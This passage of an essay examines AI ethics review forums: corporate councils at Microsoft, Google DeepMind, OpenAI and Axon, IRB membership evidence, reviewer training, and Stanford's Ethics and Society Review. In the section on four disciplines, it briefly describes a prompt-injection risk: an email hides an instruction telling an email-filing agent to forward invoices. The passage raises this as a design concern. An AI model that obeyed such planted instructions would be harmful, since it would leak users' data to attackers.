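The best-known external forum is Meta's Oversight Board, whose members can overrule the company's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds a trust, which funds and manages a separate company that contracts the board's members. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of no other ethics board that could make binding decisions, and they expect few companies to give up so much control. They also note that an external forum has to rely on public information and whatever the company decides to share, so even a powerful one may be badly informed.

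Someone must also make the final decision when the forum and a project team disagree. If the project's own manager decides, review is little more than consultation. A senior executive is further from the project but may have promised the product to customers. Directors are even further away and can overrule the chief executive, but they usually work part-time and depend on management for information. Schuett and colleagues mention an arrangement under which directors can override a forum only by a majority at least as large, proportionally, as the forum's. Under that rule, if eight of a forum's twelve members opposed a project, a board of nine directors would need six votes to let it go ahead.

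### What three companies' forums can do

In its account of the Sensitive Uses programme, Microsoft describes the work mainly as guidance. A year earlier, Microsoft's *Our 2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) used the phrase "hands-on counseling". Microsoft also says that oversight before release verifies that teams have dealt with risks appropriately, which sounds closer to an approval step. But in the programme account, Microsoft does not claim that reviewers can block a release, nor does it give their disciplines. According to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*, the company has claimed that it declined to build and deploy some applications. So some projects do not seem to go ahead, though it isn't clear whether the reviewers or the executives stopped them.

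Microsoft's Responsible AI Council sits above the programme and holds quarterly oversight meetings. Its leaders are Brad Smith, the company's president and a lawyer by training, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer. The other members are corporate vice presidents from engineering, sales and business functions. The members' seniority gives the council authority, but a job in sales does not provide the expertise in ethics, law or sociology that a non-technical reviewer is meant to bring. Microsoft's responsible AI leaders also report regularly to a committee of the board of directors.

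At Google DeepMind, the Responsibility and Safety Council is an internal group that evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI principles and advises the teams. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* names its two chairs, chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and vice president for responsibility Helen King, but not the other members or their disciplines. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) says that a separate Launch Review forum "approves model releases", but does not say who sits on it. Another council, made up of Google's senior managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet, makes recommendations on the long-term effects of artificial general intelligence.

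In September 2024 OpenAI announced that company leaders would brief its Safety and Security Committee, a committee of directors, on safety evaluations of major models, and that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with its concerns. Its members then were Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning; Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency; and Nicole Seligman, a lawyer who had been general counsel of Sony. None of the four was an ethicist or social scientist.

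| Body | What it examines | Stated power | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Sensitive Uses programme | Uses that meet one of three conditions | Guidance and oversight before release | Disciplines not given |
| Google DeepMind, Responsibility and Safety Council | Research, projects and collaborations | Evaluation and advice | Two chairs named |
| Google DeepMind, Launch Review forum | Model releases | Approval | Not named |
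| OpenAI, Safety and Security Committee | Safety of major models | Can delay a release | Four directors in 2024, one of them a lawyer |
| OpenAI, Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | Effects of products on users' well-being | Advice | Eight researchers and other experts |

At Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the bodies with a stated power over releases are different from those with the clearest ethical or social remit. This need not be a problem if their advice reaches the people who decide, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

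An internal forum's place in the company can also change. According to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), Google planned to move a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind in early September 2026 and into the part of the company that handles lobbying and public policy. Some employees feared that the move would make the team less independent and less able to identify risks in new models. King leads the team, according to Darth Sahara's *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), published on the Russian technology site iXBT. The move's effect on the council she co-chairs is unclear. Moving a team away from the engineers whose models it assesses may not make it less independent, but objecting to the company's products is awkward from within a department whose job is to defend the company in public.

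Recent commitments by the companies don't obviously give non-technical reviewers a larger role. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to have outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Neither description mentions a requirement to include ethicists, lawyers or social scientists, so a company could apparently keep both promises with only engineers and accountants.

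### OpenAI's well-being council and adult mode

OpenAI introduced its eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI on 14 October 2025. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes the members as leading researchers and experts on how technology affects emotions, motivation and mental health. Their role was to advise, ask questions and help define healthy use of AI for people of all ages.

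A few hours later Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to adults. He hadn't warned his own staff, according to The Decoder, an AI news site, and he defended the plan by writing that "We are not the elected moral police of the world". The timing was a bad sign, because a forum set up to advise on healthy use would have been an obvious place to take the idea first.

In January 2026 the council unanimously opposed the feature, which the company called adult mode. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that members warned that users could develop an unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT and that children would almost certainly find ways to access the feature. The Decoder's account of the dispute includes the phrase "sexy suicide coach", which suggests that the advisers were blunt.

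The warning about children partly concerned something measurable. OpenAI planned to use software to identify adult users, and the Journal reported that at one point the software classified about 12% of underage users as adults. With around 100 million teenage users, that error rate would let in about 12 million. A council of psychologists can reasonably ask how low that number must be before launch, even though it can't reduce the number itself.

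OpenAI kept working on the feature and planned to allow only erotic text at first, not images, voice or video. This made the product less extreme but did not address either warning, since people can become attached to a chatbot through text alone and children can read the text. Early in March the company postponed the launch indefinitely but said adult mode was still coming. It said it wanted to concentrate on work that mattered to more users, and that internal concerns and technical problems had also contributed to the delay.

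This hardly counts as a success for the council. The "internal concerns" may have included the members' warnings, but the company mainly cited its priorities, and the failures of the age check could have justified a delay even without the council. OpenAI also did not say that the members had persuaded it. The council did continue, however. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in late February, says that the company was working with its experts on a feature that lets adult users name a trusted contact. OpenAI seems to have found the council useful for designing a safeguard, but it did not treat the members' unanimous objection to a product as a reason to abandon it.

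### Axon's ethics board and the Taser drone

Axon makes Taser weapons and body cameras for the police. Its outside ethics board had some success for several years. In their resignation statement, Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), the members said they had influenced some of the company's decisions, such as not putting facial recognition on its body cameras.

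In 2022 the board considered a small pilot study in which police would use a Taser-carrying drone only where it might keep an officer from firing a gun. The members voted 8–4 to recommend that Axon not go ahead, according to their statement quoted in AI News. Four members evidently thought that a weapon which might save someone from being shot was worth testing, so informed people could disagree about this case.

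A few weeks later, after the mass shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced a much larger plan. It would develop armed drones, station them in places at risk of mass shootings, including schools, and surround those places with cameras that streamed live video. Input reported that the board had never considered the use of drones in schools or the live surveillance. The members learned of the plan before the announcement and pleaded with Axon to pull back. Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022) accuses the company of bypassing its commitment to consult them.

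Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, had wanted such drones for years and, according to Fortune (2022), had set out the idea in a 2019 book. He argued that the drone could save lives and that the public should be able to discuss it. This is a fair defence of publishing an idea, but not of ignoring a promise to consult. On 6 June, nine board members resigned. The board had 12 members according to AI News and 11 according to Schuett and colleagues, but 12 fits the earlier vote.

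Axon halted its plan for a Taser drone, at least for the time being, as nine members of its ethics board resigned, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). The resignations probably had more effect than the vote, although armed drones in schools would have been controversial without them. They also ended the board as a working body. Later in 2022 Axon set up a new Ethics & Equity Advisory Council, which gave outside experts a narrower role than before. Schuett and colleagues describe the council as giving feedback on a limited number of products.

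In both cases a chief executive made a public promise before the reviewers had considered what he was promising. After that, accepting their advice would have meant a public retreat. A forum's rules should therefore require review before any announcement of a product that meets the conditions for review, including announcements in the chief executive's speeches and social media posts. The Axon case also supports tying each review to a described use. A recommendation on a drone that replaces a police gun gives little guidance on drones in a school, so a change of that size should start a new review.

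### Whether the advice should bind

Schuett and colleagues think that boards with legally binding powers are likely to be more effective, and that granting them is a more credible commitment to safety. OpenAI and Axon illustrate why. Management can accept most of a forum's recommendations and still refuse the ones that matter, because advice is hardest to follow when it concerns a product the company badly wants. If an advisory forum reports that management accepted 95 of its 100 recommendations, the five rejected ones should therefore be examined first.

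Companies are reluctant to give a forum a veto, and when they do, they may limit it to small decisions. Meta's Oversight Board can restore or remove individual posts, but it can't veto a new product. An advisory forum may review far more projects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would send 40 projects a year to an advisory forum but only 10 to a forum with a veto. If one in five should be stopped and either forum would spot all of those, the advisory forum would object to 8 projects and the binding one would stop 2. The advisory forum would then stop more bad projects as long as management accepted more than a quarter of its objections. It would compare less well if the projects management insisted on were also the most harmful.

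A veto may also change how people behave. A team that fears one has a reason to tell the forum as little as possible. Reviewers may become too cautious, since people are likely to blame them for a harm they allowed but not for a benefit they prevented. Other staff may check their own work less carefully if they think the forum will catch any mistakes, a danger that Schuett and colleagues raise about boards that support risk assessments. The size of these effects is hard to estimate because there are so few binding forums to study.

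Another objection to letting reviewers decide is that expert knowledge doesn't confer political authority, as Murray said of an early ethics body for genetics. But nobody elected either OpenAI's council or its chief executive, Altman, and his remark about moral police applies to his own choices as much as to the council's. The stronger objection is that directors are legally responsible for the company, and the law may limit how much of that responsibility they can hand to a forum whose members would not have to answer for a bankruptcy.

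Most organisations should probably start with a forum that teams must consult but whose advice management may decline. But if a project could seriously harm people who have not agreed to take part, it seems reasonable to let the forum delay it until directors have considered its objections. This power is weaker than a permanent veto, but it would have mattered at Axon, where the immediate problem was haste.

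### Between advice and a veto

The least demanding option is to require management to reply in writing. When management declines a recommendation, a named person has to answer each objection by a fixed date, before the project goes further. That person should state whether management disputes the risk or accepts it, and what evidence would change its mind. In OpenAI's case, a proper reply on underage users would have included an acceptable error rate for the age check and how the company would measure it. On emotional dependence, the company might have promised a small trial with a condition for stopping. Saying that other work had a higher priority would not have counted, because that addresses neither objection.

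A written reply takes little effort and leaves a record that directors, or perhaps a court, can read later. It can also become a formality, with a lawyer drafting a careful page for every refusal, so someone outside the project should be able to send back a reply that doesn't answer the objection.

Publishing the advice puts more pressure on management, since employees, customers and journalists can then see what it refused. Axon's first board published two annual reports. But companies have legitimate secrets, and a detailed account of how someone could misuse a model might itself be dangerous. Members may also write more cautiously than they would in private, and managers may stop asking questions when they expect an embarrassing answer. A forum could reduce some of these problems by publishing a summary after a set period, with the number of recommendations that management accepted, changed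 and declined. Outsiders would learn more from those numbers alone than from Microsoft's count of reviews, which doesn't show whether anyone took the reviewers' advice.

An appeal to the board of directors is most useful when the dispute is with the chief executive, whom few others in the company can overrule. Schuett and colleagues recommend a direct line to the directors, ideally to a committee that deals with risk. The appeal should not pass through the managers whose decision is in dispute. At Microsoft, responsible AI leaders regularly meet a board committee, which gives them such a channel, although they also work for the company's management. An appeal achieves little if the directors care mainly about profit or know nothing about the subject, so the forum may need the right to bring an outside expert.

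Directors could also agree to overrule the forum only by a majority at least as large as the forum's own, which would give a united forum more weight than a divided one. Overruling Axon's 8–4 vote would have taken two-thirds of the directors. OpenAI's council was unanimous, so every director would have had to support adult mode. That may be too strict, because a single director could block the product. The rule also gives forum members a reason to hide their disagreements so that they look united, and a forum that does this loses much of the benefit of including different disciplines.

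None of these devices works if the forum can't meet when it needs to. Axon's board met officially only twice a year, with contact in between as necessary. Schuett and colleagues point out that a forum that can meet only when the company invites it cannot respond to an emergency. If the rules require too many members to be present or to agree, the forum may also be unable to make a decision. A small number of members should be able to call a meeting within a few days, by video if necessary.

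Members who have tried everything else can resign. Schuett and colleagues list the threat of public resignation as a way to influence a company without legal power, and the Axon case suggests that it can work. But members can resign only once, and the forum then loses the people who cared enough to object. Members must also be free to explain why they left, so they should refuse any confidentiality agreement that would prevent them from saying that the company declined their advice.

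## Choosing the members

IRBs have mixed scientists with outsiders for decades. In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB membership* (2020) requires each board to have at least five members with varied backgrounds. At least one must be mainly concerned with scientific areas and at least one with non-scientific areas. At least one must come from outside the institution and have no immediate family there.

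The minimum membership for an institutional review board is low. According to Klitzman (2012), in *Institutional Review Board Community Members*, an office at the NIH decided that one person can be both the non-scientist and the outsider, so a board could consist of four of the institution's scientists and one outsider. The attendance rule adds little. A meeting needs a majority of the members, including a non-scientist, according to *Who, exactly, needs to be in attendance*, guidance from UAMS, an American medical university. If the non-scientist and the outsider are different people on a board of five, three members can approve a study without the outsider present.

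The categories are also a poor fit for an AI forum. HHS classifies members by how their training, background and occupation incline them to view scientific activities. By that test, a sociologist might well count as a scientist and a sales executive as a non-scientist. A forum should therefore name the disciplines it needs. In China, it must also follow the 2026 membership rules.

### How much a lone outsider contributes

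The most direct evidence comes from researchers who sat in on meetings. Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012), in *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*, recorded 17 meetings at large medical research centres. Community members, the usual IRB term for outsiders, seldom served as a study's main reviewer and were hesitant about that role. As second or third reviewers, they participated less than other members. They played a markedly greater role when they were not assigned to review a study, and then talked more than others about what consent forms disclosed.

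Many non-scientists see their job in the same narrow way. Allison, Abbott and Wichman (2008), in *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH*, surveyed 28 of them, and nearly three-quarters of those who replied thought their main duty was reviewing the consent document. These members also felt that their boards listened to them, according to *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research*, but members at academic medical centres were less happy. Klitzman cites a survey by Sengupta and Lo of 32 non-scientific and outside members, 88% of whom had occasionally felt intimidated and disrespected by the scientists. About 72% of the 32 had advanced degrees, so a law professor on an AI forum may feel the same way.

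It isn't even clear what outsiders care about most. Lidz and colleagues found that they raised confidentiality more often than other reviewers did. But in a survey by Rothstein and Phuong, which Klitzman also cites, outside members were less likely than others to call confidentiality very important. According to Relias Media's *Nurses can add ethical focus to IRB deliberations*, Rothstein, a sociologist, concluded from his survey that boards should worry less about outsiders and add more nurses, and that one nurse would not be enough. The nearest equivalent at an AI company may be someone in customer support, who hears from users every day.

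*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) examined 38 studies from around the world and found little evidence on which mix of members makes a board effective. Several studies reported that scientists dominated discussion, and one found that bioethicists helped by reviewing studies and teaching their colleagues. None of the 38 discussed legal expertise. Still, if the others might ignore a certain kind of member, it seems sensible to appoint more than one.

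### Four disciplines and one email agent

Suppose a company plans to release an AI agent that reads a user's email, files it, drafts replies and sends the routine ones without asking.

An engineer will probably start by asking what an attacker could make the agent do. Anyone can email the user, so anyone can give the agent text to read, including a hidden instruction to forward the last ten invoices. The engineer will want to know how often the agent follows such instructions in tests and which of its actions the user can undo.

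A lawyer is more likely to notice that other people wrote much of what is in the mailbox. The user accepted the company's terms, but the user's doctor, clients and relatives did not. A lawyer might ask whether the company has a lawful basis for processing their messages, and whether the user is bound by the contract if the agent accepts a supplier's offer. A solicitor who switched the agent on might also breach a duty of confidence to clients.

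The ethicist asks questions that would remain even if the law were clear and the software worked perfectly. Should someone who receives a condolence letter know that a machine wrote it? If the agent finds a message in which a teenager talks about suicide, should it interrupt the user or file the message?

A sociologist would ask who really uses the account. Couples share passwords, assistants run their managers' mail, and an abusive partner may have the user's phone. An agent that can summarise a year of messages in ten seconds makes spying much easier. The sociologist may also want to observe an office where half the staff now reply within a minute, to see how this affects the other half.

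There is some evidence that people from different professions begin with different concerns. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) describes training sessions in which participants worked on the same cases. Those with a legal background went quickly to privacy and discrimination, while many engineers and AI researchers began with technical robustness and safety. Policymakers and people from civil society often began with discrimination and well-being.

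The disciplines are most useful when they work on the same detail. An obvious safeguard is to ask the user before the agent sends anything. If the agent sends 40 messages a day, the sociologist doubts that anyone will still be reading the prompts after a week. The lawyer points out that each click may count as authorisation, which could shift liability to the user. The ethicist thinks it unfair to blame someone for approving messages that the company knows nobody reads. The engineer then proposes asking only when a message goes to a new recipient, commits money or quotes another conversation. If that covers one message in twenty, the user sees two prompts a day and may read both. To get this far, members have to pool what they know, which groups in the hidden-profile experiments often failed to do.

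### Learning to question engineers

The lawyer also has to understand the engineer's answer well enough to notice what is missing. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call this interactional expertise, which means knowing a field's language well enough to question its practitioners without being one. They contrast it with contributory expertise, the ability to do the field's work.

The idea came from Collins's long time among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. According to Physics World's *Spot the physicist*, he became so fluent in their language that he could essentially pass as one of them. To test this, he and Evans proposed an imitation game in which a real expert questions several people, including the sociologist. They also ran versions with colour-blind people, who have heard others talk about colour all their lives. In these experiments, people who had spent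 long enough in conversation with a group sounded just like its practitioners, while people who had not were easy to identify.

This is encouraging for reviewers who can't write code. But the game tests whether someone sounds like an expert, while a forum needs people who can find faults in what experts tell them. A reviewer who picks up the engineers' language may also pick up their assumptions. Collins also had years to learn his field, whereas a forum member may have only a few days a month to follow one that keeps changing.

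Even modest technical fluency helps members ask more specific questions. A newcomer may ask only whether an email agent is secure, and the team will say yes. With more preparation, the same reviewer could ask whether the tests hid instructions in attachments as well as in message text, whether the attackers knew how the defence worked, and what the agent did when the defence failed.

Reviewers are unlikely to learn this from a reading list. New members should use the product for a few days, sit in on design meetings and go through a failed test with an engineer. An engineer from another project should also answer their basic questions in private before a review. A long-serving IRB administrator told Klitzman that "sometimes I think my questions are stupid", and people who feel that way tend not to ask. Most community members in his study received little or no orientation, and one interviewee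 recalled being told, "Just do what everyone else is doing". However, one institution with about 220 board members employed someone full-time to recruit and train them.

### Mock reviews and training for engineers

Prégent and Grinbaum's framework uses mock reviews to train reviewers and design exercises to train engineers. Participants first use a checklist to identify the most serious ethical issues in an invented project. They assign each issue to one of seven broad requirements, such as privacy or human oversight, and choose up to eight practical measures from a long list. Finally, they look for conflicts between the measures, such as when logs that make a system accountable also expose users' private lives. A session lasts about three hours, half of it in groups of up to seven.

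One mock review concerns NeverAlone, an AI companion for families with children. Reviewers must consider whether children will become dependent on it and whether the company may reuse what it learns about the household. The exercise limits them to eight measures because they otherwise tend to demand dozens without asking which are feasible.

In the engineers' exercise, a passenger gets out of a self-driving taxi at an airport but can't open the boot, and the taxi drives away with his suitcase, which contains his medication. The operator's software records a hardware failure, and he gets the suitcase back two days later. Engineers sometimes focus on one technical problem in such a case and overlook the rest. Here they might repair the lock without asking why the software recorded only a hardware failure when a passenger had been separated from his medication.

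Since the two groups make opposite mistakes, a forum could reasonably have them do some exercises together. It is not known whether the training works. Prégent and Grinbaum ran eleven pilots with about 430 participants, but 250 were engineering students at a single event, and only one pilot, with 15 people, was for working AI researchers and engineers. They collected informal feedback and did not measure what participants had learned.

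### Google's council of 2019

Training does not help a forum that collapses before it meets. On 26 March 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. MIT Technology Review wrote in *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019) that Google hoped the council would help it deal with ethical problems without "press scandals, employee protests, or legal trouble". Google's announcement, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019), named eight members, including a philosopher, a behavioural economist, a mathematician and a former diplomat. It did not describe any of the members as a lawyer. The council was to meet four times that year and consider issues such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning.

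The main objection was to Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. In an open letter, which Fortune (2019) reported on 1 April, Google employees called her views "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" and accused the company of valuing "proximity to power" over the well-being of those groups. The Week's *Why Google has dropped its AI ethics board* reports that nearly 2,500 employees signed the petition to remove her. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* adds that critics also objected to her organisation's scepticism about climate change, and that the choice of Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, reopened old arguments. Alessandro Acquisti, the behavioural economist, resigned within days. On 4 April, nine days after announcing the council, Google ended it, saying it "can't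 function as we wanted".

Walker had promised "diverse perspectives" and stressed that members spoke for themselves, not for their institutions. On these grounds, including a conservative was reasonable. Google's products serve people of every political opinion, and a council that shared the staff's opinions would be bad at predicting how everyone else would react. One member out of eight could not have decided anything alone. But the employees had a serious reply, which was that the council would advise on systems that could harm the groups James was said to have spoken against, and the announcement named nobody from an organisation representing those groups.

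Google gave up on the council before anyone could see whether such a mixed membership would work, so the episode can't settle that argument. Google's appointment process is easier to criticise. The company introduced James as a public policy expert without explaining what she would contribute to a review of, say, facial recognition. If Google had first published the purpose of each seat, its staff could have argued about whether the council needed a conservative, and what would disqualify a candidate, before a particular person's reputation was at stake.

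### Appointment, terms and pay

Whoever appoints the members should write the seat descriptions first and then openly invite applications, because word of mouth mostly reaches people whom the institution already knows. Klitzman found that IRBs often recruit by word of mouth, and that some community members were retired researchers or former employees. Staff and affected groups should be able to comment on a shortlist. The appointers should answer objections instead of counting them, or any well-organised group could block a candidate. The executives whose products the forum reviews should not make the final choice, which could go to a committee of directors and existing members.

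Three-year terms, renewable once, seem about right. Members need perhaps a year to become useful, and those on Google's council would have served for only about nine months. But members who serve for very long may become insiders. If a third of the members leave each year, most of those who remain will already know one another. The organisation should be able to dismiss a member early only for reasons it has stated in advance, such as a serious breach of confidence.

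MRCT Center's *Approaches to Support IRB Members* (2022) lists several ways to recognise members' work, including release from teaching, library access and payment. An employee needs time off from other duties, and a professor may value a lighter teaching load. Outsiders without a salaried job need to be paid, or only people who can afford to work unpaid will be able to serve. The fee should be the same for a community worker as for a professor, and it should not depend on what the member recommends. If a forum meets twelve times a year and each meeting takes a day and a half including preparation, six outside members at $1,000 a day would cost $108,000 a year.

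Payment creates its own conflict of interest, since a member who relies on the fee may want to please the company. Publishing the fee and limiting the number of terms reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. For conflicts over a particular project, forums should copy the federal rule for IRBs, which lets a member with a conflicting interest answer the board's questions but not otherwise take part in the review. The rule should cover members who own shares in the company, receive grants from it, work for its competitors or have close ties to the project team. One community member in Klitzman's study was the office manager of a research company whose studies her board reviewed. Employees with shares have some interest in every launch, which is a reason to keep them in the minority.

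Members will see trade secrets and security weaknesses, so a company can fairly ask them to sign a confidentiality agreement. The agreement should state what is secret and for how long. It should allow members to report suspected lawbreaking to a regulator and to say publicly that management declined their advice. It should also let them describe a project in general terms to people it may affect, because they can't consult those people otherwise.

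### People affected by the systems

IRBs have struggled to decide whom an outside member represents. One board in Klitzman's study relied on an American Indian member to advise on research with Indian communities, then discovered that this person knew little about the culture. Another praised clergymen who recommended its studies in church, which helped with recruitment but made them promoters of research they were supposed to review. Choosing someone to represent the people affected by the email agent is even harder, because they include everyone who writes to its users.

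This is a good argument against expecting one person to speak for a whole group, but a weaker one against giving affected people a seat on the forum. They may see risks differently from the professionals. Tumilty and colleagues cite a study in which healthy people rated typical research risks higher than they would be rated under federal regulations. A forum ought to hear that disagreement before it decides, even though the study doesn't prove the public right.

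The main alternative is a separate advisory panel. Another study that Tumilty and colleagues reviewed compared non-scientists on ethics boards with members of community advisory boards. The non-scientists thought they lacked expertise, while the advisory board members saw themselves as experts on their own communities. People may well speak more freely when a meeting is held to hear about their experience, but such a panel has no vote and may hear about a project late.

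It seems best to do both. Two permanent members who have been affected by such systems can insist that somebody consults the right people about each project. International guidelines for health research similarly recommend that committees include former study participants if possible, and invite advocacy groups to meetings about research on vulnerable people. For the email agent, the forum might consult a domestic violence charity and some office assistants, whose jobs the agent would change.

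### A forum with nine seats

The following design is for a company with products like the email agent.

| Seat | Reason |
|---|---|
| 1. Machine-learning engineer, employee | Knows how the company builds and tests its models |
| 2. Security engineer, employee | Looks for ways to attack or misuse the system |
| 3. Machine-learning researcher, outsider | Can contradict the two employees when they call a change impossible |
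| 4. Lawyer, outsider | Knows privacy and liability law, and does not have the company as a client |
| 5. Ethicist, outsider | Points out the moral choices in a design and whom they leave out |
| 6. Sociologist or anthropologist, outsider | Studies how people use such systems at home and at work |
| 7. Customer-support worker, employee | Hears what goes wrong for users after a launch |
| 8. Member from an affected group, outsider | Knows what it is like when such a system makes a mistake |
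| 9. Member from a different affected group, outsider | Brings other experience, and means that neither of the two is alone |

Six of the nine members are outsiders, and they should choose the chair from among themselves. A meeting needs five members, including an engineer, someone from seats 4 to 6 and someone from seat 8 or 9. The last requirement is practical because either of two people can meet it. If each independently misses one meeting in five, both will be absent from only 4% of meetings, whereas a single member would be absent from 20%.

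The design leaves out psychologists, doctors and specialists in children's safety, among others. The forum can invite them when a project needs them, which is probably better than adding seats, because a large committee gains little from members who rarely speak. In *Institutional Review Board Use of Outside Experts*, a national survey of American IRBs, 55.4% of respondents said their boards used outside experts, though only 18.4% of those approached replied. Most of these boards chose experts they already knew, which a forum looking for disagreement should avoid.

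A university can fill most of the specialist seats from its own departments, as Stanford does, but will have to look elsewhere for the last two. A small company could begin with five members: an engineer, a lawyer, a social scientist with some training in ethics, and two people from affected groups. This forum would have no independent engineer, so the company should pay for one whenever the other members can't judge what the company's own engineer tells them.

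## Running a review from submission to decision

Once a forum has members, it needs a way to turn a project description into advice that the team can act on. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review is probably the best procedure to study, because its organisers have published their instructions, figures and a fairly frank account of their mistakes. Its funder, the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), awards a few large grants and many smaller "seed" grants to the university's researchers.

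### The statement

Every team that applies to HAI adds a statement of about a page to its proposal. Bernstein and colleagues describe the two parts of the form they used in the first year. Researchers first described the risks of their work to the society it was aimed at, to groups within that society, and to the rest of the world, including countries where someone might abuse the results. They then named principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and turned them into design decisions for their own project. If they lacked the expertise to do this, they had to say how they would get it.

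The step from principle to design decision is the most useful part. Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, which gives applicants their instructions, suggests taking this step separately for each risk. One of its examples is a sensor that governments or employers might use for surveillance. The principle is that the people being sensed should have control, and the design decision is to run the software on the user's own device and keep the data there. A reviewer who agrees with the principle can still notice if a design doesn't follow it, and someone can check later whether the team built the sensor that way.

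The organisers added the second part of the form because early applicants would name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely, which is a temptation for people asking for money. Teams now also have to propose mitigations, meaning specific changes that make a named harm less likely or less severe. Likelihood still matters, and a team should not have to redesign a project because of a far-fetched danger, but it is reasonable to expect evidence from a team that calls a risk remote.

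### From merit review to recommendation

HAI judges the scientific merit of the proposals first and sends the panel only those it wants to fund. This spares the panel from reading about projects that won't be funded, but by the time it starts work, both the team and the funder already want the project to go ahead.

At least two panellists read each proposal. One comes from the project's broad field, such as medicine or engineering, and another brings a different perspective. Each reader scores the project from 1 ("no concern") to 5 ("very concerned") and comments on three questions. What are the ethical challenges and the possible harms to society? Has the team found principles or strategies for dealing with them? Has it built these into the research design? The chairs use the scores, which the researchers never see, to choose projects for discussion and to set a cut-off for requesting a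 reply.

Panellists write their comments before they meet, so each can record something the others missed. But the meeting concentrates on the most controversial or challenging projects, so a risk that both readers underestimate may never reach anyone else. The outcome also depends on how the chairs combine the two scores, which Bernstein and colleagues do not explain. Scores of 1 and 5 have the same average as two scores of 3, but the 5 may come from the only reader who understood the danger. A forum that copies this system would do better to use the higher score.

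At the meeting, the readers describe each project and their reactions to it, and the other panellists add suggestions. The chairs and panellists then decide which projects to recommend immediately and which teams must respond. After a short editing period, every team receives both readers' comments, without the readers' names. If a team has to respond, one of the chairs becomes its contact, so that a professor doesn't have to argue openly with a colleague over the colleague's grant. The chair shows the two readers the team's response, asks for their views and drafts an answer. The exchange continues by email if the two sides are getting closer, or in a meeting if they aren't.

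According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, the exchange takes one to two weeks, and the researchers add their replies and commitments to their statement in writing. The panel then sends its recommendation to HAI. HAI releases no money until it receives the recommendation, but it makes the final decision. If the researchers and the panel cannot agree on an approach, HAI's leaders decide.

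Margaret Levi, a political scientist who helped found the panel, described its role even more modestly. In Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI’s Negative Impact* (2021), she said that "the decisions are ultimately up to the individual researcher". But researchers may feel less free to decide while their funding is on hold.

### A stress sensor for the workplace

One of the first seed grants went to a team from medicine and electrical engineering that wanted to detect stress at work without an invasive device. In their statement, the researchers recognised that an oppressive employer or a repressive government could use such a sensor to watch people. But they promised only to take privacy and users' control seriously, and offered no principle or design decision in response.

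The panellists asked which specific features would address the risk. One of them also pointed the team to earlier work on giving participants their own stress readings. The researchers met the chair responsible for their project and then wrote a reply, which dealt mainly with how they would protect their data. This did not answer the panel's question, because storing data securely in a Stanford laboratory would not stop a company from later selling the sensor to the managers of a call centre.

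The researchers then promised that every paper from the project would explain the privacy-protecting parts of the design and why they mattered. The panel thought this promise and the conversations were together appropriate to the level of risk, and recommended the grant.

Anyone can check whether the promise was kept by reading the papers, so it is better than a promise to take privacy seriously. But it is weak protection, because although it may influence other researchers, an employer who wants to monitor staff can ignore it. Keeping the data on the user's device, as in the organisers' own example, would protect staff better, because the employer would have to alter the system to get the data. Bernstein and colleagues withhold the project's technical details, so it is hard to tell whether the panel could have insisted on this.

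The panel was more lenient with a team of earth scientists and computer scientists who planned to build remote-sensing models for sustainability work. The team argued that authoritarian states already had the resources to collect data for mass surveillance, so the project would add little to the danger. The panellists replied that this assumed such states would find other datasets more attractive. The argument was reasonable, but it depended on that assumption, and the panel did not require the team to address it.

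A third project, led by the civil engineering professor Sarah Billington, changed more. Her team was designing buildings to sense and respond to the well-being of the people inside. The panel worried that an employer might use the sensors to monitor staff, or run the building purely for productivity. Billington told HAI that her team had already been discussing privacy but hadn't fully considered what future employers in the building might do. The team began looking for new ways to aggregate and anonymise the data, and expanded its research to cover how people do and do not want their data used. HAI published this account on its own news site, so it is presumably one of the better outcomes.

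### The first year

In its first year, 2020–21, the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked all six teams seeking large grants and ten of the 35 seeking seed grants to respond to its comments. Three of the ten seed-grant teams went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported every project.

That result could mean that the exchanges fixed whatever was seriously wrong, or that panellists were unwilling to stop a colleague's grant. At least one member was interested in vetoing several projects, so panellists disagreed to some extent about how strict to be.

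Bernstein and colleagues sorted the risks in the 35 seed proposals by theme. For each main theme, the table gives the number of projects in which the researchers raised it and the number in which a panellist added it.

| Theme | Raised by researchers | Added by panellists |
|---|---|---|
| Data, participants or users who are not representative | 18 | 6 |
| Matters that belong to an IRB | 14 | 6 |
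| Involving the right people in design and deployment | 13 | 8 |
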